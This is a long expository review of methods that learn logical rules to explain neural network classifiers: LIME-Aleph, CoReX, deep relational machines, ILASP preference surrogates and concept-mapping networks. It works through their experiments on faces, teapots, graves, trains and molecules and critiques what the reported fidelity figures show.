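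Keeping one more image region can change the learned rule. Rabold trained a network to recognise towers with a blue block at the bottom and a green and a cyan block stacked on it in either order. When he kept the three regions that LIME ranked highest, the rule for one tower required a cyan block directly on another block. With four regions, it required a cyan block somewhere above a blue one. Both rules are true of every such tower, but also of some arrangements that are not towers. Rabold calls the choice of these settings an open problem.

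### When a missing fact counts as false

Under the closed world assumption, anything missing from the facts counts as false. If the facts for a face do not include glasses, the person may not be wearing any, the detector may have missed them, or nobody may have trained a detector for glasses.

With CRP, a fact can also be missing because the concept, though visible in the image, had too little relevance to the network's decision. Finzel and colleagues describe an image of a teapot that the network labelled correctly but that Aleph's rules did not cover. The rule that covers most other teapots requires a spout. This teapot has one, but its relevance fell below the cut-off, so it never entered the background knowledge. A rule containing `not has_a(A, spout)` therefore means that no spout was relevant enough to the decision. This may be useful to know, but most people would read the rule as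 meaning that the object has no spout.

The assumption is safer in Rabold's master's thesis, where the program itself hides the patches and deletes the facts about them. But an image cannot contain nothing, as Finzel and colleagues point out, so a hidden patch leaves a flat area of colour that the network may respond to.

### Who names the parts

The people who marked the training images give a detector its name, but CRP's filters have only numbers. For example, one rule learned with CoReX classifies an image as a teapot if concept 27 is above concept 311. To make such a rule readable, a person looks at the images in which each filter contributed most and names the filter.

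Rabold's master's thesis compares explanations learned with and without human labels for parts of an image. He explained how Inception V3, a network that sorts photographs into about 1,000 classes, classified a photograph of a goldfish and one of a school bus. In each experiment, he made 200 versions of the photograph with different patches hidden. A version was a positive example if the network's score for the class was at least 0.25. Aleph first learned from automatic facts about colour, size and patch number. For the second round, Rabold added a person's labels for the patches, such as "eye", "striped", "rubber" and "windshield", along with human and automatic relations.

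| Photograph | Facts | Rules learned | Agreement with the network | Positive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | automatic | 6 | 190 of 200 | 186 |
| Goldfish | automatic and human | 8 | 189 of 200 | 182 |
| School bus | automatic | 11 | 195 of 200 | 176 |
| School bus | automatic and human | 9 | 192 of 200 | 176 |

The human labels did not improve agreement, but the differences of one and three versions are too small to show that the labels reduced it, particularly with one photograph of each kind. Agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule that classified every version as a goldfish would have agreed with the network on 186 versions in the first experiment, only four fewer than Aleph's six rules. All the figures come from the versions Aleph learned from.

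Human labels made some rules easier to read. With automatic facts, the goldfish rule with the widest coverage required one olive patch and one chocolate-coloured patch. With human labels, one rule required only the eye and covered 105 of the 182 positive examples and no negative ones. Seven of the eight goldfish rules used a human label, but only five of the nine school bus rules did, and the rest still relied on colours and patch numbers. The goldfish rules with human labels contained no relations, and the school bus rules contained only one, which placed an unspecified patch above part of the back windows.

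A filter's name is misleading if the filter responds to more than one thing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer. Neurons and filters that do this are called *polysemantic*. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give an example from ResNet-50, a design that Finzel and colleagues also use. Filter 1660 in its penultimate layer responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To check whether the filter was detecting one feature shared by both, they compared which filters in the previous layer contributed to its response to each. The two patterns of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same pattern. This was below their threshold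 of 0.5, so they counted the concepts as distinct.

If someone names filter 1660 after looking only at clocks, they might call it "digits", and an image of a cauliflower would then enter the background knowledge as an image containing digits. CRP makes this mistake easy because it selects the images for naming from the target class. *PURE* (2024), which describes a method for separating such mixed features, notes that a dominant feature can also hide a weaker one. Looking at the images from every class that activate the filter most strongly would catch some of these cases. Hesse and colleagues split the filter in two without changing the network's output. Across the polysemantic filters they found, each new filter responded to its own concept at least as strongly as the original had, and hardly at all to the other. Their method covers pairs of concepts that belong to different classes.

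The assumption that each filter represents one concept may be least safe in a network's last layers. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scored filters in the last two stages of ResNet-50 by whether the image patches that excite them most fall into distinct, nameable groups. Filters in the final stage scored substantially higher than those in the stage before. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, because scores are higher when the groups match the dataset's classes, and later layers are closer to those classes. Still, the result is a reason for caution about CoReX, which takes all its concepts from the last convolutional layer.

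Larger models still have this problem. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that behave alike in independently trained vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. These shared neurons become more selective as models grow, but their number grows more slowly than the total number of neurons. At a typical rate from the study, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared ones, and the rest remain less selective. The models are transformers, so the figures do not apply directly to the convolutional filters used in Bamberg. They do suggest that an analyst could name more neurons with confidence in a larger model, but that these would be a smaller share of the total.

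## Learning rules that imitate the network

Once the inputs have become facts, Aleph needs examples labelled by the network. The user's choice of inputs largely determines where the rules will match the network.

### Weighting examples by distance

Aleph's default score counts every example equally, which is a drawback for a local surrogate because a rule can score well by covering many graves that look nothing like the one to be explained. For the ancient graves, Rabold and his co-authors therefore replaced the score with a cost that depends on distance. Each example *e* has the weight

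c(*e*) = 1 / (1 + d(*e*))²,

where d(*e*) is its distance from the chosen grave. Every positive example that a rule covers lowers the rule's cost by this weight, and every negative example it covers raises the cost by the same formula. Aleph looks for the rule with the lowest cost.

The chosen grave itself has distance 0 and weight 1. A grave at distance 1 has weight 1/4, and one at distance 4 has weight 1/25. Here are three invented rules for an iron age grave, all of which cover the grave itself:

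| Rule | Other iron age graves covered | Viking graves covered | Default score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 at distance 1 | none | 3 | −1 − 0.50 = −1.50 |
| Q | 6 at distance 4 | none | 7 | −1 − 0.24 = −1.24 |
| R | 3 at distance 1 | 1 at distance 4 | 3 | −1 − 0.75 + 0.04 = −1.71 |

The default score ranks Q above R. If the user allows a rule to cover a negative example, the new cost function reverses that order, because a mistake about a distant grave adds little to the cost.

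The formula is sensitive to the units of distance. In the table's units, ten graves at distance 4 outweigh one at distance 1 (0.40 against 0.25). If someone rescales the images so that all distances are ten times as large, the single nearby grave outweighs the ten distant ones (0.0083 against 0.0059).

The choice of distance measure also matters. Rabold compared the graves pixel by pixel, but first shrank the pictures considerably. The drawings are mostly empty, so two identical graves a few pixels apart would otherwise share almost no dark pixels and seem very different. In a later experiment with a network that tells dogs from cats, he found 20 images similar to a chosen cat by comparing the outputs of the network's last feature-extraction layer, which summarise each image. Neighbours are then images that the network represents alike, which suits an explanation of the network better, but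 the user needs access to its internals.

The graves also tested whether Aleph could recover a relation. In their second version, each grave contains a row of five stones in up to five sizes. The program labels a grave iron age if three neighbouring stones anywhere in the row increase in size from left to right. Rabold chose a grave whose stones were medium, smallest, smallest, small and largest, and added nine other iron age graves and ten viking ones. Aleph returned two rules:

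- the second, third and fourth stones increase in size;
- the fourth and fifth stones are both larger than the third.

The rule about the second, third and fourth stones matches one of the program's rules. The other learned rule nearly matches another, but it doesn't require the fifth stone to be larger than the fourth. Rabold suspects an unlucky sample caused this. No learned rule covers an increase in size over the first three stones. Aleph correctly ignored the outline, the corner stones, the orientation and the number of stones, which play no part in this version.

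Because of these errors, the learned rules disagree with the program about 650 of the 3,125 possible rows. The program labels 700 rows iron age, and the rules label 900. If every stone is equally likely to have any of the five sizes, the two agree on 79.2% of graves, barely better than the 77.6% from labelling every grave viking. This is again a stricter test than a local surrogate has to pass, but it shows that users should not apply the rules to graves in general.

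### Swapping parts of an image

Unlike the graves experiment, the next step, LIME-Aleph, explains single decisions by a trained network. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, start from LIME's ranking of image patches. LIME hides patches to find out which ones matter, but this does not reveal whether their arrangement matters. LIME-Aleph therefore keeps the patches and swaps their positions:

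1. LIME ranks the patches, and the program keeps the *k* highest.
2. The program records each patch's colour and every relation between the patches.
3. For each relation, it makes a copy of the image in which the two patches have changed places, and works out the facts for that copy.
4. The network scores the copy. If the score for the class is at least a threshold θ, the copy becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one. The original image is always positive.
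5. Aleph learns rules from these examples.

The test images were 32 by 32 pixels and showed coloured blocks on a red background. The blocks sat in an eight-by-eight grid, so any two could change places without leaving a gap. The classifier was a small convolutional network trained from scratch.

In one experiment, an image belonged to the class if a green block was to the left of a blue one. The network reached 93.47% accuracy on validation images. For an image that it gave a score of 0.898, LIME-Aleph with *k* = 3 and θ = 0.8 produced three positive and four negative examples. Leaving out the conditions that B and C are parts of image A, the learned rule was:

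```
concept(A) :- has_color(B, green), has_color(C, blue), left_of(B, C).
```

This is exactly the rule behind the images. It also fits all seven examples, and a different image led to an equivalent rule. One of the three patches was background, which Aleph correctly left out.

The towers, with a green and a cyan block stacked on a blue one, were harder to explain. The network reached 98.70% validation accuracy and gave the chosen tower a score of 0.949, but the learned rule depended on the number of patches:

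```
concept(A) :- has_color(B, cyan), on(B, C).                           % k = 3
concept(A) :- has_color(B, cyan), has_color(C, blue), top_of(B, C).   % k = 4
```

There are six ways to stack the three blocks, so it is possible to check both rules completely.

| Stack, from bottom to top | Tower? | Rule for *k* = 3 | Rule for *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, cyan, green | yes | yes | yes |
| blue, green, cyan | yes | yes | yes |
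| green, blue, cyan | no | yes | yes |
| green, cyan, blue | no | yes | no |
| cyan, blue, green | no | no | no |
| cyan, green, blue | no | no | no |

The rule for *k* = 3 gets four stacks right and the rule for *k* = 4 gets five. Rabold suggests reading the two together, since one excludes cyan from the bottom and the other puts blue below cyan. But the stack of green, blue and cyan satisfies both rules even though it is not a tower.

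The way LIME-Aleph makes its examples probably explains this error. With *k* = 3, it produced five positive and six negative examples, and the rule fitted nine of the eleven (81.82%). A column of three blocks has ten relations: four for each pair of touching blocks (on, under, top of, bottom of) and two for the outer pair. Swapping the blocks in each relation gives ten examples, and the original is the eleventh. But there are only three pairs to swap, so the eleven examples show only four different images.

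The reported numbers fit an original tower of blue, cyan and green. Swapping cyan and green still gives a tower, which accounts for four positive examples besides the original. Swapping blue with cyan gives four negative examples, and swapping blue with green gives two. The rule for *k* = 3 misclassifies those last two, so it gets nine of the eleven examples right. No single swap turns this tower into green, blue and cyan, so Aleph's examples did not include that stack, which would have shown that the rules were too general. Two swaps in a row would have produced it.

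The threshold also affects what the rules imitate. With θ = 0.8, an image that the network scores at 0.7 becomes a negative example, even though the network rates the class as more likely than not. The rules therefore describe the images that get a high score, which are not quite the same as the images that get the label.

Most photographs do not consist of interchangeable squares. Swapping an eye with a much larger window, for example, would leave a hole where the window was and cover part of the image around the eye. Rabold accepts that LIME-Aleph therefore does not work in every domain. Rabold and colleagues suggest using relevance inside the network to find small important regions, then cutting them all to a standard shape.

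### Networks with relational inputs

Deep relational machines avoid this problem because their inputs are already logical features. Srinivasan and colleagues tested them on seven collections of molecules, each with a few hundred to a few thousand examples. Three concern whether a molecule causes mutations, causes cancer or is toxic, and four compare candidate drugs for Alzheimer's disease. A program drew random features from chemical background knowledge, such as kinds of rings and functional groups, giving each network roughly 2,000 to 7,000 inputs.

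To explain the label of a test molecule, the method looks for training molecules whose inputs differ from its own in at most five places. The network labels these neighbours. Those with the same label as the test molecule form E+, and the rest form E−. The program then searches the features that are true of the test molecule for a combination with high local fidelity:

fidelity = (members of E+ covered + members of E− not covered) / (all neighbours).

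If E+ has five members and E− has three, a rule that covers four members of E+ and one of E− has a fidelity of (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75.

Rules often tie, and the program breaks ties with an expert's ranking of the predicates by relevance. Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate this with a classic ILP exercise, telling eastbound trains from westbound ones. Suppose the expert considers the length and roof of a car more relevant than its wheels and load, and a rule requires a short car, a closed car, a car with three wheels and a triangular load. The program can define one new predicate for "short and closed" and another for the wheels and load. The rule still covers the same trains, so its fidelity is unchanged, but one of its two parts now contains only the more relevant predicates. The program prefers this grouping to one that pairs the short car with the load. The expert who ranked the chemical predicates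 had complained about hypotheses that mix unrelated properties.

The table gives the results for neighbourhoods of up to five differences. The last column is the share of explanations in which the relevance ranking affected the choice.

| Dataset | Levels of relevance | Average neighbours | Fidelity | Choice affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 4 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Carcinogenesis | 4 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
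| Toxicity (DssTox) | 1 | 19 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Alzheimer's: Amine | 2 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Alzheimer's: Choline | 2 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Alzheimer's: Scop | 2 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Alzheimer's: Toxic | 2 | 12 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The highest fidelity scores come from very small neighbourhoods. In the carcinogenesis data, a rule has to fit only three neighbours on average, and one condition is typically enough. The program chooses the rule for its fidelity on these neighbours, so the score does not measure how well the rule would fit other examples. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that smaller neighbourhoods lead to shorter rules and higher fidelity. When they allowed ten differences in the mutagenesis data, the average number of neighbours rose from 5 to 20 and fidelity fell from 0.99 to 0.96.

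The relevance ranking could not affect the DssTox results because the expert had given all the predicates in that dataset the same rank. In the mutagenesis and carcinogenesis data, the ranking affected about four in five choices. Regrouping predicates accounted for almost none of this effect, so the ranking mostly decided between different rules with equal fidelity to the network. Fidelity alone was therefore often not enough to single out one explanation.

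The carcinogenesis network classified only 68% of molecules correctly, so a faithful surrogate has to reproduce many wrong labels. In one example from this dataset, about 400 of the network's roughly 2,000 inputs were true of the molecule. The program found a rule with perfect fidelity, and the expert could identify the molecule's class from the symbolic explanation. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one molecule and one expert.

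A later paper, *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues, 2022), uses a neural network as the surrogate, in which every node stands for a defined relational feature. Nodes combine simple features, such as "has a short car", into more complex ones. Srinivasan and colleagues used such networks to explain an existing black-box predictor on ten real-world datasets. The surrogate can be trained by ordinary neural network methods, and a reader can still look up what each node means.

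### A global surrogate for face classifiers

In the Picasso experiment, Rabold and colleagues looked for rules that would hold for a network's decisions in general. They made images of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their usual places or mixed up. They removed these parts from photographs, filled the gaps with a skin-like texture and pasted in parts from other photographs. They edited both classes this way so that traces of the editing would not reveal the class. Every face had two eyes, a nose and a mouth in the same four positions, and only the arrangement of the parts differed between the classes.

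The experiments used AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, three networks of different designs, all already trained to classify everyday photographs. The researchers retrained the later layers on 18,002 Picasso images, and each network then classified more than 99% of 1,998 test images correctly. Concept detectors supplied the facts about the facial parts. Their overlap scores included 0.228 for noses in AlexNet and 0.350 for eyes in VGG16.

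Aleph learned from 100 of the test images. For each of the two labels, the researchers chose the 50 images whose network score was closest to 0.5, the boundary between the labels. These images nearly got the other label, so they should show what determines which label the network gives.

In practice, the networks were so confident that many of the selected images were far from the boundary, including some with scores of 0 or 1. The researchers accepted this because they also wanted typical members of each class. Rabold describes the value of boundary images as an assumption and warns that a network's score is only a rough measure of its uncertainty. The experiment did not compare the selected images with 100 randomly chosen ones, so it is unclear whether the selection helped.

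For VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, Aleph found the same rule:

```
face(F) :- contains(F, N), isa(N, nose), contains(F, M), isa(M, mouth),
           contains(F, P), top_of(N, M), top_of(P, N).
```

An image is a normal face if the nose is above the mouth and some part P is above the nose. This rule does not need to mention eyes. Two identical eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four positions in twelve ways. The nose must be in the middle to have one part above it and another below. Since the mouth is below it, the eyes must occupy the two upper positions. With correct facts, the rule therefore accepts only the normal arrangement.

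The rule for AlexNet replaces the last line with different conditions:

```
           contains(F, P), left_of(P, N), top_of(P, M), top_of(P, N).
```

The rule requires some part to be above both the nose and the mouth, and also to the left of the nose. It doesn't directly require the nose to be above the mouth. It excludes a face with the two swapped only because `left_of` fails if the vertical distance is more than twice the horizontal one. In the invented face from the discussion of positions, the lower position is 75 pixels below the eyes and 32 pixels to the side. If the nose is there, `left_of` fails because 75 is more than 64, twice the horizontal distance, and the rule correctly rejects the face. But if the detector places the nose 12 pixels too high, the vertical distance is only 63 and the rule accepts the face.

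The researchers then applied each rule to all 1,998 test images and compared the result with the network's label.

| Network | Agreement | Images on which rule and network differ |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.60% | 8 |
| AlexNet | 99.05% | 19 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.75% | 5 |

Of the three rules, AlexNet's disagrees with its network most often. The narrow margin in `left_of` may be one reason, though the network and its detectors also differ from the others. All three scores are high, but a rule that only described normal faces would also agree with networks this accurate on nearly every image.

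### Preferences between recipes

Some networks compare two items and predict which one a person will prefer. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, by Fossemò, D'Asaro and colleagues, covers both local and global surrogates for such networks. The data are the preferences of 54 people among 100 popular recipes from an Italian cooking website. The researchers sorted the recipes' 277 ingredients into 36 classes and 12 broader groups. Spaghetti, for example, belongs to the class of dry pasta, which belongs to the pasta group. Each person contributed 210 comparisons, for a total of 11,340. Each comparison is labelled to show that the person prefers the first recipe, prefers the second, or has no known preference.

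Aleph learns which examples belong to a class, which is awkward for preferences. The researchers instead use ILASP, an ILP system that can also learn from examples of one item ranking above another. It learns *weak constraints*, which do not forbid anything but add to an item's cost. The item with the lower total cost ranks higher. An invented theory for one person might look like this, in simplified notation:

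```
:~ contains(fish).       [2]
:~ contains(dry_pasta).  [-1]
```

Fish adds 2 to a recipe's penalty, and dry pasta subtracts 1. Baked sea bass has a penalty of 2, spaghetti with tuna 1, and apple tart and mushroom risotto 0. The surrogate predicts that this person prefers the spaghetti to the sea bass and the apple tart to both. It predicts no preference between the tart and the risotto, because their penalties are equal.

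To imitate a network, ILASP learns from the network's answers instead of the person's. The network can supply an answer for any of the 4,950 pairs that one hundred recipes form, far more than the 210 that each person judged. This requires a way to generate suitable pairs, but not the original training data.

The main difficulty is that ILASP's running time grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. The researchers reduce the number of features with principal component analysis, which replaces many columns of data with a few weighted combinations of them. They report that this shortened the running time and increased fidelity even in the worst cases. Because a combination of many ingredients has no natural name, this reduction can also make the theory harder to read, so they designed the procedure to keep the explanations transparent. A related system, FastLAS, is faster but cannot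 yet learn weak constraints from rankings.

Each constraint in the example refers to the properties of a single recipe, so the constraints are not relational in the way the rules about faces are. The theory compares two recipes only through their total costs, and that comparison is built into ILASP's language rather than learned.

### Rules that list features

NeSyFOLD, by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, learns rules whose conditions come directly from the filters of a trained convolutional network. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, each filter's activation is converted to true or false for an image. A learning algorithm then finds default rules with exceptions, and an automatic procedure gives the filters readable names. In the review's example, a rule classifies an image as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. The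 rules can then classify images themselves, and another program produces a justification for each decision.

The bedroom rule lists which objects are present and absent, but not how they are arranged. This may be enough for many scenes, since a sink is good evidence against a bedroom wherever it stands. But the Picasso faces all contain the same parts, so a rule about which parts are present would accept all of the faces or none. Such rules could separate the two classes only if some filter responded to the arrangement itself.

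*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* also describes a training method that penalises most filters for each class, so that only a small group can respond strongly. With fewer active filters, the rules should be shorter. But this training changes the network, so the rules explain a network that may behave differently from the one the user would otherwise have trained.

Researchers have also extended NeSyFOLD to vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. Transformers are harder to describe with rules because they lack convolutional filters, which often detect local parts of an image and so can serve directly as conditions in the rules.

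None of these surrogates imitates a language model. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for rules that describe only individual features in a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input. A surrogate for a whole language model would need predicates for everything in a text that can affect the output, including word order, meaning and facts about the world, whereas the faces needed only three kinds of parts and two spatial relations.

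## Learning rules that analyse concepts and relations

CoReX, the concept- and relation-based explainer by Finzel and colleagues, is the most developed use of ILP for analysis. An analyst can read the theory it learns to see which parts and positions go with a label, ask why a particular image fails a rule, and group images by the rules that cover them. In each case, the analyst still has to work out whether a finding describes the network or only the images.

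### The CoReX algorithm

The user picks a target class, such as teapots, and a contrasting class, such as vases. CoReX then takes these steps:

1. The network labels every image, which sorts the images into positive and negative examples.
2. For each image, CRP computes the relevance of every filter in the last convolutional layer. CoReX keeps the filters above the cut-off as concepts.
3. CoReX draws a polygon around the image region behind each concept.
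4. It compares the polygons in pairs and records which spatial relations hold between them.
5. Once all the facts are ready, Aleph learns a theory from them with its default settings.

The user can also mask filters before the second step, or forbid certain concepts and relations in the last one. In CoReX's notation, the rule about the spout is:

```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
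```

Here `pos` marks a concept with positive relevance and `neg` marks one with negative relevance. The body of the rule is a single condition, which requires a spout and a handle that both support the label, with the spout further to the right than the handle.

This compact notation may favour relations. Suppose the spout is to the right of the handle in every image that has both. A rule requiring only the two parts would then cover the same images, but with two conditions instead of one. Aleph tries short rules first, so it would probably return the relation. An analyst can check for this by replacing the relation with the two parts and counting how many more images the rule covers.

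The facts may also reveal part of the network's output. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the network's score for the class. An image with a high teapot score therefore has more total relevance, and more of its filters may pass the cut-off with a plus sign. A theory could then predict the label partly from the number of positive concepts, regardless of what those concepts show.

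### Four pairs of classes

Finzel and colleagues chose datasets whose two classes are likely to have the same parts in different arrangements. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

| Dataset | Classes | Network | F1 on test images | Training images given to Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso | normal and scrambled faces | VGG16 | 0.992 | 500 |
| Adience | women and men | VGG16 | 0.870 | 400 |
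| ImageNet | teapots and vases | VGG16 | 0.920 | 331 |
| PathMNIST | cancerous and healthy colon tissue | ResNet-50 | 0.971 | 496 |

The Adience photographs show faces with varied backgrounds and lighting. Finzel and colleagues expected hair to appear in different places in the two classes because of its length, and they note that such differences probably reflect bias in the data. PathMNIST consists of microscope images 28 pixels wide, originally in nine classes. Finzel and colleagues kept the cancer class and merged samples from the other eight into one healthy class. The teapot and vase pictures came without labels, so they used the original VGG16's predictions as the "true" classes before retraining the network's later layers.

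For every dataset except the teapots and vases, CoReX learned one theory from training images and another from test images. The first should show what the network learned in training, and the second should show whether the explanation also applies to new images.

Only the Picasso faces require a rule to mention how the parts are arranged, because both classes contain exactly the same parts. In the other datasets, a network could classify images by their parts alone. One PathMNIST rule classifies an image as cancerous if it contains concept 110, and covers 197 of the 250 training images that the network labelled cancerous. Finzel and colleagues call for more datasets in which the class depends on relations.

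### What the theories contain

On the Picasso faces, CoReX produced a much more fragmented theory than the single rule about nose and mouth that Rabold and colleagues had found for VGG16. The rule with the widest coverage on the test images classifies an image as a face if concept 282 is above concept 396, and it covers only 62 of the 250 normal faces. The theory uses 31 concepts in total. When Finzel and colleagues grouped the images by the rules that covered them, 117 images each had a combination of rules that no other image shared.

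The likely reason is the source of the facts. Rabold and colleagues trained a detector for noses, so every nose became the same predicate. In CoReX, a nose may activate one filter in one face and a different filter in the next, and Aleph has no information that both filters respond to noses. CoReX removes the need to mark images, but readers have to recognise for themselves that several rules may describe the same arrangement.

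The theories for the Adience test images are more compact. These are the most widely applicable rules for each label:

| Network's label | Rule | Images covered |
|---|---|---|
| Female | concept 259 above concept 496 | 169 of 215 |
| Male | concept 259 above concept 417 | 144 of 185 |

Both rules have the same relation and upper concept, so only the lower concept can separate the labels.

In the best-known finding from the dataset, Finzel and colleagues report that the largest group of images labelled female consists mainly of faces with "eyes above of smiling mouth". The eyes are above the mouth in any upright photograph of a face, so the informative part of the rule is the smile. The finding supports the claim that smiling is associated with the label "female" in these photographs, and CRP's relevance scores suggest that the network used the smile. The finding does not show that the network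 compares the positions of eyes and mouths.

The spout rule is better evidence of a relation, since a spout can be on either side of a handle. The direction in the rule probably comes from the photographs. A teapot facing left is still a teapot, so a network that recognised teapots more readily when the spout was on the right would have learned how the photographers usually placed them. A simple test would be to mirror the images and see whether the network's labels change.

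The concepts in a theory also depend on the learner. Finzel and colleagues repeated the experiments with Popper and found similar concepts in the examples they compared, including handles, spouts and lids. But Popper's theory for the teapots contained 3 concepts when the search had to introduce concepts before relations, and 370 when relations came first. Both theories agreed with the network on every image, so at least 367 concepts in the larger theory are unnecessary for reproducing the network's labels. An analyst who takes every concept in a theory to be important would draw very different conclusions about the network from these two theories.

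### Asking which condition an image fails

When a theory and a network disagree about an image, the analyst can check the image against a rule one condition at a time. CoReX automates this with a small Prolog program. It usually takes the rule with the widest coverage, tries to prove it for the image, and reports in words what was missing. For the rule about the spout, there are two main ways to fail:

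- the image has a handle but no relevant spout;
- the image has both, but the spout is not to the right of the handle.

A list of parts could not provide an answer like the second. Finzel and colleagues propose the method mainly for images that the network has misclassified, because it identifies what an image would need in order to satisfy the rules for the target class.

However, the answer describes the surrogate, not the network. If a vase fails the rule because it has no spout, adding one will make the rule hold, but the network may still classify the object as a vase. The only way to find out is to run the network on the edited picture.

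The proof for one teapot failed because its spout fell below the relevance cut-off. Finzel and colleagues use this case to show how the surrogate can reveal images that deviate from the general pattern. The network still labelled the image "teapot", so it must have got enough support from other features. It therefore does not need a highly relevant spout to apply that label, though it may usually rely on one.

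### Grouping images by the rules that cover them

Several rules in a theory often cover the same image. CoReX counts how many images fall under each combination of rules. Three rules give eight possible combinations, including the one in which no rule covers the image. Large groups show what is typical of a label, while small groups and uncovered images may merit closer examination.

A small group of the Adience test images shared a rule that involved a border artefact. The artefact was relevant enough to pass the cut-off, so the network is more likely to be using it than a property that merely occurs in the images.

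One image in the same dataset was not covered by any rule. It showed a man whom the network had classified as a woman. Finzel and colleagues conclude that the network used none of the most relevant concepts for this decision, and that ILP can help to identify abnormal behaviour in this way.

The network classified 36 of the 200 men in the test set as women, but looking for uncovered images found only one of these errors. The theory disagreed with the network on only one of the 400 images, so the rules for "female" must have covered the other 35 men, as a faithful surrogate's rules should. To learn about those 35, an analyst would have to look inside the groups, for example by checking whether most of them are in the group with the smiling mouths.

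The evidence from CoReX is thus stronger for concepts than for relations. The theories accurately describe which relevant concepts go with which labels in the images they were learned from. There is also some evidence that the network uses the concepts, both from the relevance scores and from masking, which lowered performance in most of the experiments. There is no comparable evidence that it uses the relations, because CoReX computes them from the polygons and masking a filter removes a part without moving it.

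### Mapping networks and a known theory

It is hard to judge an analysis when nobody knows the right answer. *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of artificial pictures for which a correct theory exists. The pictures show trains against coloured backgrounds, and the dataset includes logical definitions of several kinds of train. For example, a war train has a reinforced car (double walls) and a passenger car (a circle inside), and an empty train has nothing in any of its wagons.

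Fulde (2023), in a review also titled *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, describes the experiments in detail. Ferreira and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on 25,000 images, each to recognise one of three classes called type A, B and C. All three were about 99% accurate. The team then trained a small *mapping network* for each of 11 concepts, such as "war train" or "has a long wagon". A mapping network receives activations from the main network and outputs whether the image that produced them contains the concept. The main network does not change during this training.

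Mapping networks resemble the concept detectors used for the Picasso faces, but they classify the whole picture without locating anything in it. They therefore need only a yes-or-no label for each training image, whereas the detectors need every part outlined. In this experiment, 800 labelled images were enough. However, a program cannot compute spatial relations from the networks' outputs, so any relation has to be part of a concept from the start.

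The last step uses DL-Learner, a system that resembles ILP but produces theories in description logic, a family of languages for defining classes in terms of other classes. Ferreira and colleagues gave it the main network's labels for 3,000 images and the outputs of every mapping network that was at least 90% accurate. They repeated the experiment 20 times and tested the theories on 1,000 other images.

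| Class | Dataset's definition | Most frequent learned theory | Agreement with the network | Agreement with the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | war train, or empty train | the same | 99.72% | 99.92% |
| B | passenger train, or long freight train | passenger train that is not empty, or long freight train | 98.71% | 99.83% |
| C | mixed train, or rural train | the same | 99.33% | 99.52% |

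On average, a theory used only three of the 11 concepts. The extra condition in the theory for type B looks odd, because no train should be both a passenger train, which has circles in its wagons, and an empty train, which has nothing in them. The condition can make a difference only if the mapping networks' outputs contradict each other, so it probably corrects for their mistakes rather than describing the trains or the main network.

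The last two columns are not directly comparable. Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement with the network by applying each theory to the mapping networks' answers, which contain errors, but measured agreement with the true labels by applying it to the correct concepts.

They also tried the method with concepts at different levels. With concepts that describe whole trains, the learned theories were logically equivalent to the dataset's definitions. With concepts that describe wagons, the theory for type A was less familiar. According to the slides of a talk by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, a train had to meet two conditions:

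- it has a passenger car, or it has no freight wagon;
- it has a reinforced car, or it has no passenger car.

A train with a passenger car automatically meets the first condition and needs a reinforced car to meet the second. A train without a passenger car automatically meets the second condition and must have no freight wagon to meet the first. So the theory accepts trains with both a passenger car and a reinforced car, which are war trains, and trains with neither passenger cars nor freight wagons, which are more or less empty trains. This theory is close to the dataset's definition but harder to recognise. Agreement with the network fell to an average of 94.55% for type A and varied a lot between runs.

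Ferreira and colleagues conclude that their theories are faithful to what the networks have learned. Their results show that the theories predict the networks' labels and that a simple model can recover the concepts from the activations, but they are weaker evidence that the networks use those concepts. As with the Picasso networks, rules that correctly define the classes would agree with networks this accurate on nearly every image, so one would expect to recover the dataset's theory from any accurate network.

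An earlier experiment on the same dataset comes a little closer to the question of use. As Leite and colleagues report, concepts that belong to the definition of a network's class were easier to read from its activations than unrelated ones. Often a handful of activations was enough:

| Concept, read from the type A network | Activations used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| War train | 10,480 | 97.19% |
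| War train | 4 | 99.30% |
| Empty train | 10,480 | 99.37% |
| Empty train | 2 | 99.42% |

This suggests that training made the network represent the concepts its task required. But the network's output also partly reveals these concepts. A train that the network classifies as type A can only be a war train or an empty train, and the activations near the output reflect that classification. Changing the four activations and checking whether the label changes would be a stronger test.

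### Symmetry in graphs

The methods so far need a program to turn pictures into parts and relations, whereas in a graph the relations are already part of the input. A graph consists of nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule, and edges that connect them. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node. In every round, each node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours, so after three rounds a node's numbers reflect everything within three steps of it. To classify the whole graph, the network typically averages the numbers over all nodes.

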